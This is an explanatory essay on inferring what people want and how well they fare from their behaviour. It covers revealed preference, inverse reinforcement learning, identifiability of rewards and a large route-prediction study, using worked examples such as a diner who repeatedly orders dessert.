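# Inferring What People Want and How Well They Are Doing from Their Behaviour

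## What is observed and what is inferred

Preference inference is the estimation of what a person wants from what that person does. Economists have practised it since the 1930s, mostly using purchases, and they call the result a revealed preference. Since about 2000, machine-learning researchers have worked on a related problem, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes a sequence of actions and estimates the rewards the actor was pursuing. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields began separately and arrived at nearly the same mathematics. AI researchers want to infer preferences because designers often cannot write down what a system should aim at, and a system that could work out what people want from their behaviour would not need the full list in advance. Some also hope that such a system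 could estimate how well people are doing, but that requires a further argument.

A woman eats at the same restaurant every evening, orders dessert every time, and wishes each morning that she had not. After a month, the restaurant has a record of thirty orders. Anyone can use it to predict the next one, but it is harder to tell what she wants. She may want dessert more than anything she gives up for it, and grumble out of habit. She may want to sleep well but give in when the waiter comes round. She may wrongly believe that the sorbet has no sugar, or she may take whatever the waiter names first. The record would be the same in each case. Even if her orders match her wants perfectly, the desserts may still be bad for her.

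If a woman buys a dessert and later regrets it, her regret is evidence that the sales record doesn't contain. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of social media sessions that people later regret, treats regret as the user's own comparison, after the fact, of what they got with what they could have had. That makes regret useful evidence, but not conclusive. People tend to regret what they did in the short run and what they failed to do in the long run, so a woman who gave up dessert for good might come to regret that too.

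### Perceiving, choosing, preferring, faring

What a person perceives, what she chooses, what she prefers, and how well she is doing are four separate things. Economists connect them through assumptions, any of which can be false. According to Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, the standard economic model assumes that people see the options as they are, that some ranking fits all their choices, and that this ranking is the one they have in mind. Economists who go on to talk about welfare also assume that the ranking in the mind reflects wellbeing.

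An observer can misread a choice by not knowing how the chooser saw the options. In an example from Rubinstein and Salant, a manager receives two candidates' files in an alphabetical pile and picks A. An observer concludes that the manager thinks A is the better candidate, but the manager never looked inside the files and just likes taking the one on top. A chooser's false beliefs can also mislead an observer. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) retells the case of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi in the belief that it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi will be bad at predicting what Sam eats next. Inattention causes similar errors, because a shopper who never noticed a product has not rejected it. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) warns that naive revealed preference can go wrong for this reason, but argues that a good enough model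 of the inattention can repair the inference.

People can choose what they don't prefer even when they understand the situation perfectly. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, cites a task called "Less Is More", in which a child points at one of two trays and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often keep pointing at the tray with five treats even though they know this gets them the two on the other. Taken literally, these choices imply that they prefer fewer treats. Rubinstein and Salant describe the extreme case of a person who, through some fault or a bad rule of thumb, always picks the option that makes them least happy. This person's choices are perfectly consistent, so a ranking fits all of them, but that ranking is the reverse of their real preferences.

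*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) reports survey data on the gap between preference and wellbeing. The researchers asked 2,699 people which option they would choose in hypothetical decisions and which they thought would leave them happier or more satisfied. One decision was between a job paying $80,000 a year with seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with six. The two answers agreed 83 percent of the time on average, with a range from well below 50 to above 95 percent depending on the scenario, the respondents and the wording. People chose the money more often than they expected it to make them happier. Sense of purpose, control over life, family happiness and social status helped to explain choices that expected happiness did not.

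Eighty-three percent is high, and predicted happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice. But respondents were forecasting both their choices and their happiness, so the survey cannot measure how well real choices match the wellbeing that follows. Agreement was also lowest in the scenarios modelled on decisions students considered important in their lives, where a mistaken inference would do the most harm. These findings also assume that wellbeing is what happiness and satisfaction questions measure, which philosophers dispute.

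### Why watch people instead of asking them

The alternative to inferring what people want is to ask them. A survey asks people what they want or how they feel, and a rating puts a number on one item. In a labelled comparison, the usual kind of data for training chatbots, a person sees two items and marks the better one. Every answer takes somebody's time, whereas behavioural records accumulate as a by-product of ordinary life, so there can be far more of them. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences that Google researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips without having to ask drivers how much they minded hills. The number of trips is about forty thousand times the number of people in the survey by Benjamin and colleagues.

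People also describe themselves inaccurately. Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* gives the example of someone who talks at length about classical music but whose Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in a year. Economists tend to trust the listening record over the person's description. One might still not fully trust the record, because it does not show who was in the room or whether anyone was listening.

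A survey can ask about choices nobody has ever faced, whereas logs, however extensive, cover only situations that have occurred. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) argues for using stated choices for this reason, and says revealed-preference analysis is unlikely to reveal much about what populations want from public policy. Benjamin and colleagues add that self-reports may be a better guide than behaviour when temptation, social pressure or bargaining within a family distorts what people do. The dessert orders are plainly such a case. But survey respondents face no penalty for careless or flattering answers.

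Inferring wants is useful because a program that only learns to copy or predict behaviour works only in situations close to those already on record. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the tax, so past data don't directly show what a cut would do. Economists estimated what Danish car buyers want, then computed how people with those wants would act under taxes nobody had tried. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut pollution. This result assumes that the buyers were pursuing their wants competently.

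### Revealed preference

Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 to rid economics of utility, which most economists then thought unmeasurable. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, a shopper who buys bundle x when bundle y cost no more reveals a preference for x over y. Under Samuelson's weak axiom, the same shopper cannot reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended this rule to longer cycles, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. Both assumed that the economist knows what the shopper would buy at every possible price. Sydney Afriat removed that assumption in 1967. He proved that some utility function fits a finite list of prices and purchases if and only if the list passes a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's test. His proof also shows how to construct such a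 function from the list.

Some quite sensible people fail the test. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who first strikes out any hotel that another on the list beats on both stars and price, and then weighs up the rest. Suppose there are three:

| Hotel | Stars | Price per night |
|---|---|---|
| Astoria | 5 | $250 |
| Bristol | 4 | $140 |
| Corona | 3 | $150 |

A traveller prefers the Corona, a hotel with a garden, to the Astoria, and the Astoria to the Bristol. Offered only the Corona and the Astoria, they choose the Corona. Offered all three, they first rule out the Corona, because the Bristol has more stars and costs less, and then choose the Astoria. No single ranking of the hotels explains both choices, but the traveller is following a definite procedure. Rubinstein and Salant prove that an observer who sees enough choices of this kind can reconstruct both steps, provided the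 observer knows or guesses what sort of procedure to look for.

An analyst could restore consistency by counting "the Corona when the Bristol is on the list" as a different option from the Corona alone. With enough relabelling of this kind, every record becomes consistent and the test no longer rules anything out.

Choices that pass the test may not show what would make a person happiest, as the consistent minimiser of happiness has already shown. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, argue that this holds even if the person is perfectly rational. Suppose a woman picks cake over a painful death whenever she is offered the two. Her choices are still compatible with the hypothesis that she would be happiest if someone imposed the painful death on her without a choice, because no choice of hers could reveal a preference about not choosing. Nobody believes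 this of her, but we can rule it out only by assuming that having to choose does not change how she ranks the outcomes, and her behaviour cannot confirm that assumption.

The assumption sometimes fails in ordinary life. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, a character called Norma splits a sum of money equally when the decision is hers, because she would feel responsible for keeping it all. She would prefer a third party to give her everything, but if a planner lets her choose that arrangement, she feels responsible for the choice and still splits the money. The paper's remedy is to combine choices with people's reports of their own wellbeing.

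Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether a preference is anything more than a pattern of choice. Some recent writers hold that, at least in economics, it is not, since economists have mostly choice data and this view spares them a risky inference from behaviour to mental states. Beck replies that the inference is worth making if one wants to explain or predict, and the example of Sam and the wasabi supports this. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, takes a preference to be a person's overall comparative judgement of the options, which causes choices and so cannot be identical with them. Only Hausman's view leaves open what the woman in the restaurant prefers. If her preference were just her pattern of ordering, she would prefer dessert and we would have nothing left to infer.

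### Policies, rewards and planners

A formal model makes the open question precise. Suppose the woman arrives each evening either rested or tired. She can order dessert, in which case she sleeps badly and arrives tired the next evening, or decline it and arrive rested.

A *policy* is a rule that gives her action, or the probability of each action, in each state. Her policy is to order in both states. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action for how much she wants it, such as 2 points for an evening on which she is rested and 1 point for a dessert. A *planner*, a term from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), takes in a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all of the person's rationality and bias. One possible planner maximises only tonight's reward. It returns "order", because 1 point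 is more than none. Another also includes the reward from every later evening, giving each evening 0.9 times the weight of the one before. Under this planner, a dessert adds 1 point tonight but removes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points tomorrow, so the planner returns "decline".

Now raise the value of dessert to 3 points. The far-sighted planner returns "order", because 3 is more than 1.8. Two quite different women therefore produce the same till receipts:

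| | Short-sighted diner | Dessert lover |
|---|---|---|
| Points for a dessert | 1 | 3 |
| Points for being rested | 2 | 2 |
| Planner | tonight only | all later evenings, at 0.9 per evening |
| Policy | order every night | order every night |
| Total value of always ordering | 12 | 32 |
| Total value of never ordering | 20 | 20 |

The totals start from a rested evening. Each column is a *planner-reward pair*, a planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy. A restaurant that took dessert off the menu would leave the first woman 8 points better off and the second 12 points worse off. The first woman's policy has a *regret* of 8, the value it loses against the best available policy, whether or not she feels any regret.

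The first column also includes a discount rate chosen by whoever is doing the evaluation. The 12 and the 20 both count tomorrow at 0.9, although her own planning gives tomorrow no weight. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) uses one function for the utility that matters to welfare and others for the values and decision rule the person actually follows.

Finally, a *utility function* assigns a number to each whole outcome or history of the world. Adding up discounted rewards gives one such function, but it cannot capture some wants. If the woman wants dessert at most once a week, the value of dessert tonight depends on the previous six evenings, which a reward based only on tonight's state and action cannot take into account. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the limits of using reward functions to represent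 what people want. A modeller can get around it by including the past week in the state, but this requires many more states.

### Bayes' rule and the choice of a prior

How should an observer divide belief between the two women? Bayes' rule gives the standard answer. For a hypothesis H and data D,

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

The belief in H after seeing the data is proportional to the belief before, the *prior*, times the probability of the data if H is true. Thirty orders in thirty evenings has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so an observer who starts at 50 percent for each woman ends at 50 percent, and would still be there after ten years of the same orders. (Most working methods assume the planner makes random errors, with better options exponentially more likely to be chosen, which makes the probabilities less extreme.) If the short-sighted diner complains on 80 percent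 of mornings and the dessert lover on 20 percent, a single complaint moves the observer from 50 to 80 percent for the short-sighted diner. But the 80 and the 20 are assumptions about how wants show up in speech and do not come from the till's records. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point that the probability of a policy given a reward function is undefined until someone specifies how likely each planner is.

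So the conclusion depends on the prior, and one old proposal for choosing it is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Making this exact requires a measure of simplicity, such as *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a one-line program can print it, whereas the record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. A *simplicity prior* gives a hypothesis written as a program *n* bits long a weight of 2 to the power of minus *n*, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit.

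Suppose that in some programming language the short-sighted pair takes 10 bits to write down and the dessert lover 13. The weights are then 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of 8 to 1, so the observer assigns the short-sighted diner a probability of 89 percent before hearing any complaints. In a language where far-sighted planning is a built-in command and looking only at tonight has to be spelled out, the lengths might be 12 and 9 bits. That reverses the ratio and lowers the short-sighted diner's probability to 11 percent. Real descriptions of a person would be much longer, and a gap of just 100 bits means odds of about 10³⁰ to 1.

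Defenders of the measure can cite a theorem that, for any two general-purpose languages, the complexities of every object differ by at most a fixed constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains the limits of this guarantee. The constant becomes negligible per symbol when the two languages are fixed and the sequence grows, but for a particular object, one can choose languages that make the difference as large as one likes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that for any favoured planner-reward pair, some language encodes it as the single digit 0. A hypothesis about one woman is also a particular object, so its complexity can depend heavily on the language chosen, and which languages count as reasonable is an open problem.

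Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 and Leonid Levin made rigorous, applies such a prior to, roughly speaking, every predictor that a program could express. It predicts a sequence by taking a weighted average of their predictions, and it updates the weights by Bayes' rule as each symbol arrives. If a computable process generates the data, the predictions converge on the true probabilities. Its total logarithmic loss, a standard measure of prediction error, exceeds that of any predictor in the average by at most minus the logarithm of that predictor's starting weight. For a predictor with a starting weight of 2⁻¹³, the excess is at most 13 bits, however long the sequence.

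Sterkenburg is sceptical of the conclusions people draw from this. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor never learns, by always choosing as the next symbol one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem only because it is incomputable, and any approximation that a computer could run loses the guarantee. The proof of the guarantee does not vindicate Occam's razor either. It needs every hypothesis to start with some positive weight, but other positive weights that add up to no more than 1 would work as well as those that favour short programs. Sterkenburg advises accepting that every usable learning method has a built-in bias and thinking hard about which bias it should be.

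A further difficulty is that the guarantees cover predictions of the next observation, not what a person wants. The short-sighted diner and the dessert lover would both order dessert again tomorrow, so even the ideal method would predict the thirty-first dessert correctly and still split its probability between the two women exactly as the choice of language had split it at the start.

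## Inferring wants when the link from wants to choices is assumed

To tell the short-sighted diner from the dessert lover, an observer has to know how each of them plans. In most working methods, the analyst assumes a particular planner in advance, so that only the reward function is unknown. If the analyst assumes the woman is far-sighted, thirty desserts in thirty evenings suggest that she loves dessert. Real people have systematic biases, and an analyst who ignores them can badly misjudge what people want. But even when the assumed planner is right, behaviour does not fully determine what someone wants.

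Inverse reinforcement learning is the main method of this kind in machine learning. It starts from a record of states, such as rested or tired, and the actions taken in them, such as ordering or declining. The analyst assumes a planner, which takes a candidate reward function and gives the probability of each action in each state. Multiplying the probabilities of all the recorded actions gives the likelihood of that candidate. The estimate is the reward function with the highest likelihood or, in Bayesian versions, a probability distribution over reward functions.

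Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an analyst with a long enough record can learn the policy by counting. As the record grows, the share of tired evenings on which the woman orders approaches the probability that she orders when tired. But inferring the reward function from the policy is a separate problem that more data do not solve.

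### Why the planner needs noise

In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kálmán asked when one can infer a controller's objective from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the question into machine learning in 2000, assuming a planner that always acts optimally. A reward function that gives every action the same number makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any record of behaviour. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

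People also do different things in the same situation, and a planner with a single best action cannot account for that. One coffee in a hundred mornings of tea would have probability zero. The usual repair is noisy rationality, which makes better options exponentially more likely:

P(a) = exp(u(a)/σ) / Σ exp(u(b)/σ)

Here u(a) is how much the person wants option a, σ is the amount of noise, and the sum runs over all the options b. As σ shrinks towards zero, the probability that the person chooses the option they want most approaches 1, and as σ grows, the options become equally likely.

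Suppose an office worker chooses tea on 73 mornings out of 100 and coffee on the other 27. With two options, the formula makes the natural logarithm of the odds equal to the difference in utility divided by σ. The odds of tea are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the utility of tea exceeds that of coffee by about σ. If σ is fixed at 1, the observed choices are about 4,300 times as likely with a utility difference of 1 as with a difference of 2, and about 59,000 times as likely as with no preference.

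But a gap of 2 with a noise of 2 gives the same probabilities as a gap of 1 with a noise of 1, and so does a gap of 10 with a noise of 10. The record determines only the ratio of gap to noise. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling travel, lists this as a standard ambiguity in the field. Analysts usually set σ to 1, which is harmless for predicting one person's choices but not for comparing people. A colleague who takes tea on 88 percent of mornings has a gap of two noise units. She may want tea twice as much as he does, or want it just as much and choose with half the noise. An office manager who could provide tea for only one of them could not tell from the records which of them would miss it more.

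Rescaling doesn't change the ratios between the strengths of one person's wants. If a driver's choices imply that an extra minute of travel lowers a route's value by 0.2 noise units and an extra dollar in tolls lowers it by 0.5, a minute is worth 40 cents to that driver whatever σ is. Transport planners use such figures to put a money value on time. But the figures depend on the model being right. If people take the toll road partly because it is prettier, and the analyst has no data on scenery, the estimated value of the time saved will include the value of the scenery.

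### Choices with consequences

Tea today does not change what is on offer tomorrow. Dessert does, because the woman arrives tired the next evening. The noisy planner therefore needs a value for the future, and three equations supply it:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[V(s′)]

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/σ)

Q(s,a) is the total value of taking action a in state s, which is the reward now plus the discount factor β times the expected value of the next state s′. V(s) is the value of being in state s. π(a|s) is the policy, the probability of taking action a in state s. The equations for Q and V together make up the *soft Bellman equation*. The ordinary Bellman equation sets V to the highest available Q. The soft version uses a smoothed maximum instead, which is close to the true maximum when one action is far better than the rest.

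The far-sighted planner again has a β of 0.9, but σ is now 1. For a woman who gets 2 points from being rested and 1 from a dessert, ordering is still 0.8 points worse than declining, but the formula now has her ordering on 31 percent of evenings, where without noise she never ordered. If a dessert is worth 3 points, ordering is 1.2 points better, and she orders on 77 percent of evenings rather than always.

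Fitting such a model takes two loops. The inner loop solves for V, which appears on both sides of the soft Bellman equation, for each candidate reward function. It can start from any guess and repeatedly substitute the result back into the equation, and the results converge because β is below 1. The outer loop adjusts the reward function to raise the likelihood. Often the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as desserts eaten and nights slept well. The outer loop then raises the weight of any feature that appears more often in the record than in the model's predictions, and lowers the weight of any that appears less often, until the frequencies match.

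Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived the same softmax policy from the opposite direction. They began by requiring that the features match. Many policies satisfy that requirement, so they chose the most random one, on the principle that an analyst should assume no more structure than the data require. Rawat and Rust report that when Ziebart's group applied the method to Pittsburgh taxi drivers in 2008, it correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes in trips held back from the fitting. This original version also counted randomness in the environment when measuring how random a policy was, which biases it towards risk-taking wherever actions have uncertain results. Ziebart's 2010 version, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the person's own choices.

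### What the noise stands for

Economists had these equations two decades earlier. Daniel McFadden derived the softmax formula for one-off choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987, in what economists call *dynamic discrete choice*. In their models, each option has its ordinary reward plus a passing shock, such as a craving or a cold morning, which the person feels but the analyst can't see. The person always takes the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel (or extreme-value) distribution, which is bell-like with a long upper tail, the choices look to the analyst exactly like softmax choices. Rawat and Rust show that the average benefit a person gets from picking options with favourable shocks equals σ times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. Machine-learning researchers add the same quantity to the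 reward as a bonus for acting unpredictably, so the two sets of equations coincide.

Since the equations are the same, the record cannot show which account of the noise is true. The accounts differ a great deal in what they imply about the office worker's interests. Let tea be worth 1 on average and coffee 0, with a σ of 1, and suppose his employer considers getting rid of the coffee machine:

| What the noise is | Average value with both drinks | With tea only | Effect of removing coffee |
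|---|---|---|---|
| Passing wants the analyst can't see | 1.31 | 1 | loses 0.31 |
| Mistakes | 0.73 | 1 | gains 0.27 |

The machine does him good if he takes coffee on the mornings when he wants it, but he is better off without the machine if coffee is a slip he makes on 27 percent of mornings. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, treats the noise as error. (In sequential problems its equations also differ slightly, because its planner values the future as if all later choices will be perfect.) A literal taste for unpredictability would give the same figures as passing wants, but Rawat and Rust see no clear reason for people to care how random their own policy is. They prefer the economists' account, and mention another in which the entropy term stands for the effort of finding out which option is better today.

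Passing wants seem the more natural explanation for a choice of drink, and mistakes for a choice of chess move, but most everyday records must contain both. An estimate of what someone wants on average can still be right if the two are confused, but a recommendation to take options away from them depends on telling the two apart.

### Many rewards behind one policy

Even with σ, β and the meaning of the noise all settled, sequential choices leave the reward function underdetermined. Taking logarithms in the formula for π gives σ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives

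r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − β E[V(s′)].

Observation gives π but not V, and any V is consistent with the observed policy. If we choose an arbitrary V and give the planner the resulting reward, Q(s,a) becomes σ log π(a|s) + V(s). The smoothed maximum of Q(s,a) over actions is V(s) plus σ times the logarithm of the sum of the action probabilities. That sum is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the smoothed maximum is the V(s) we chose, and the planner returns the observed policy. Cao and colleagues complete the proof by showing that no other value function solves the soft Bellman equation for that reward.

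The extra terms give the woman no reason, on balance, to change what she does. She receives V(s) on arriving in a state, but she already gave up its discounted value the evening before.

Suppose she orders dessert on 73 percent of evenings, rested or tired, and that the analyst correctly takes her to be far-sighted, with a β of 0.9 and a σ of 1. Three of the reward functions that fit are:

| Points for being rested | Points for a dessert | Orders now | Orders if dessert no longer spoiled her sleep |
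|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 73% | 94% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| −2 | −0.8 | 73% | 31% |

In the top row she loves dessert and puts up with the tiredness, while in the bottom row she dislikes dessert but eats it because she enjoys being tired. Every pair of numbers in which the dessert is worth 1 plus 0.9 times the value of being rested fits equally well. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a simpler version of the same puzzle, in which someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

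With two states and two actions, there are four rewards to infer, but the policy provides only two independent numbers, the probability of ordering in each state. Two numbers therefore remain undetermined. One is a constant added to every reward, which affects no choice, and the other is the value of being rested. In general, one number remains undetermined for each state.

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that this is essentially the only ambiguity once the analyst knows the discount factor and how actions lead to states, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result beyond finite lists of states and actions. It also allows for the fact that the record cannot determine rewards for things that never happen under the person's policy.

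For some purposes none of this matters. Setting V to zero everywhere gives the reward σ log π(a|s). Under this reward, the more likely the woman is to do something, the more she wants to do it. This doesn't explain her choices, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that it is good enough for comparing any two policies, provided the discount factor and the effects of actions stay the same. In the diner example, always ordering beats never ordering by 10 points in every row of the table. So an analyst can say how much worse off a ban on dessert would leave her without knowing whether she likes sleep, but only if the analyst is right about the planner. The short-sighted diner, with the same noise, would also order on 73 percent of evenings, but for her never ordering beats always ordering by 8 points.

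When the effects of actions change, the three reward functions make different predictions. If the chef invents a dessert that does not disturb sleep, they predict orders on 94, 73 and 31 percent of evenings. This ambiguity is a problem because predicting choices in new situations was a main reason for inferring wants.

Rawat and Rust describe an experiment that shows the damage in a simulated robot. In 2018 Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine used two methods to train a four-legged "ant" to walk, then disabled two of its legs. One method mixes the reward up with the effects of actions, and the ant trained with it failed completely. The other estimates the reward and the V terms separately, and with its reward the ant learned a new crawling gait. The proof that this separation works assumes that the result of each action is certain and that rewards depend only on the state. The diner doesn't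 meet the second condition, since she may enjoy the dessert itself.

### What removes the ambiguity

All the remedies add information that the original record lacks. Economists favour using an *anchor action*, an option whose reward the analyst already knows in every state. For example, if declining dessert is always worth 0, the analyst knows one reward per state. The record leaves one number per state undetermined, so these known rewards are enough to work out the rest of the reward function.

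Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous". In the diner example, setting the reward for declining to 0 in both states amounts to assuming that she doesn't care whether she is rested, and the calculation then gives the middle row of the table. If the top row is true, the model still fits her present behaviour perfectly, but it predicts that she will order the new dessert on 73 percent of evenings when she will order it on 94 percent. Some anchors are more believable. Rawat and Rust cite work by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang on people who read serial fiction in paid instalments, where the anchor is giving up on the story. Zero is a reasonable figure there because a reader who leaves gets nothing more from the story.

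*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that it is also enough to know the average reward in every state under some reference policy. In medicine, the reference policy could be standard care, and hospital records could supply the average outcome for each kind of patient. The analyst then doesn't need to find one action of known value, but the outcomes have to measure the same thing as the reward function. When the reward function represents a person's wants, measuring those outcomes comes close to asking people how satisfied they were, which is the kind of question that inference from behaviour was supposed to replace.

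Another remedy is to observe how the same person chooses in a different environment. Cao and colleagues prove that choices in two sufficiently different environments determine the reward function up to a constant. The new dessert provides a second environment. If the woman orders it on 94 percent of evenings, dessert must be worth 2.8 points to her, and the old record then implies that being rested is worth 2. Choices made under two different discount factors can serve the same purpose. Suppose her sister has the same wants but gives each later evening only half the weight of the one before, and orders the old dessert on 86 percent of evenings. Only the top row of the table fits both sisters. This method requires the analyst to know both discount factors and to be sure that the sisters want the same things, which an analyst can rarely be sure of.

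*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for whether two environments are "sufficiently different". The analyst stacks the environments' transition probabilities and discount factors into one matrix and computes its rank, the number of linearly independent columns. The reward function can be recovered, up to a constant, if and only if the rank is one less than twice the number of states.

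The same paper also shows that if the environment includes something the person cannot affect, such as the weather, observing any number of people in any number of environments will not determine the reward function. A fixed bonus for rainy days raises the value of every option equally, so it does not affect choices, and missing it does not make forecasts of behaviour worse. But missing such rewards is a problem for estimating wellbeing, because a good part of how well a life goes depends on things the person cannot influence.

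In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learning program choose the next environment after each demonstration. It picks the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward function that are still most uncertain. In one test, the researchers generated 100 random mazes, all with the same three goals of unequal value, and simulated a noisy expert walking through them. A program that chose its mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. If the expert wanders evenly around such a maze, that shows the squares within reach are all worth the same.

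If a want does not affect choices in any of the available environments, selecting among those environments cannot reveal it. Villin and colleagues prove that more demonstrations cannot reduce the resulting error. Their expert was also a simulation that followed the softmax formula with a noise level the program knew, and its wants stayed the same from maze to maze. When a person moves to a new city, her wants may change along with her circumstances.

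Finally, an analyst can choose the simplest reward function that fits the behaviour. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that may change over time, and pick out the reward function that changes least often or the one that needs the fewest features. They give an efficient algorithm that finds an exact answer for the fewest changes. This is Occam's razor with the planner held fixed, and it is useful when there are independent grounds for thinking that the wants are simple. It would do badly with the diner. Two of the reward functions that fit her record need only one feature. In one she wants dessert and doesn't care about sleep, and in the other she is indifferent to dessert and enjoys being tired. An analyst who counts features cannot choose between these two, and would reject the top row, in which she wants both dessert and rest, even if that row is correct.

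### Routes in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023), the route study mentioned earlier, is the largest published application of these methods. Its states are the world's road segments, about 200 million in total, and its actions are turns. The data are anonymised trips made over two weeks with the app's navigation switched on, 110 million for training and 10 million for testing. The largest model has 360 million parameters, most of which are separate rewards for individual road segments, and training it took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor.

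Estimating rewards was more practical for the researchers than copying drivers' turns, because the right turn at a junction depends on the destination. A copied policy would need an entry for every pair of junction and destination, while a single set of rewards for road segments works for all destinations. The company can compute and store the rewards once, and ordinary route-finding software then looks for the path with the highest total reward.

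The paper's headline result is a 16 to 24 percent improvement in "route quality", meaning how often the model's best route exactly matched the one the driver took. For cars worldwide, the fastest route matched on 38.9 percent of trips. Adding penalties that engineers had tuned by hand, for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, raised this to 42.8 percent. The learned rewards raised it to 49.6 percent, a further gain of just under 7 percentage points, or about 16 percent in relative terms. The 24 percent figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers in a smaller test region. These are real gains in prediction on a very large and messy problem, but the study didn't measure whether drivers arrived sooner or liked their routes better.

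The gain also doesn't establish one theory of how drivers choose. In tests on nine metropolitan areas, the researchers paired the same large reward model with several planners. A planner that always takes the best route matched 46.8 percent of car trips, while the noisy planners all came within half a point of 50 percent. The best noisy planner considers every path for the next ten road segments and assumes the single best route after that. The researchers suggest that people may plan similarly, considering many nearby options and approximating the rest. But this planner beat the standard maximum-entropy planner by only 0.2 percentage points, so the results support including some noise in the planner but provide little evidence about which kind.

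The reward model made more difference. With the ten-segment planner, a simple model with one weight per road feature matched 45.5 percent of car trips in the nine areas. Giving each road segment its own reward raised this to 49.3 percent, and combining those rewards with a neural network raised it to 50.3 percent. The paper shows that some of the largest segment rewards come from errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road, so the model gave that stretch a large positive reward. In Spokane, the map showed a road as open where posts block the way, and the model gave it a large negative reward.

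Both corrections are useful for finding routes, but they are false as statements about preferences, since drivers in Nottingham don't especially like the gate. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* describes a related problem: when a model leaves out part of the situation in which people choose, the estimated reward can include the effects of their beliefs or the constraints they face. The navigation app may also have affected the rewards. It suggested routes to these drivers as they drove, so some apparent preferences for certain roads could be a habit of following directions. Barnes and colleagues accept that, despite heavy filtering of the data, their model will have learned some rewards that do not reflect what users prefer.

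## Inferring false beliefs and biases together with wants

On a Monday morning, a man walks ten minutes to a café, finds it closed and walks home. Anyone who saw this would probably say that he wanted coffee and was mistaken about the opening hours. The methods in the last section rule out that explanation, because they assume that people know what their actions will lead to. An analyst using them would have to treat the trip as noise or infer that the man likes walking to closed cafés.

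Suppose a coffee is worth 5 points to the man if he wants one and nothing if he doesn't, the walk loses him 2 points, and he follows the softmax formula with a σ of 1. If he wants coffee and is 90 percent sure that the café is open, going is worth 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 points more than staying at home, and he goes with a probability of 92 percent. If he doesn't want coffee, the probability is 12 percent. The walk is therefore nearly eight times as likely if he wants coffee. But if the analyst assumes he knew the café was closed, going is worth 2 points less than staying at home whether or not he wants coffee. The probability that he goes is then 12 percent in both cases, so the walk is no evidence of whether he wants coffee.

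Different combinations of beliefs and wants can also lead to the same behaviour. A man who is 50 percent sure that the café is open but values coffee at 9 points also expects to gain 2.5 points by going. The analyst cannot distinguish him from the first man by watching one walk. Watching both men on days when they can see from the window that the café is open would help, because the analyst would then know what they believe.

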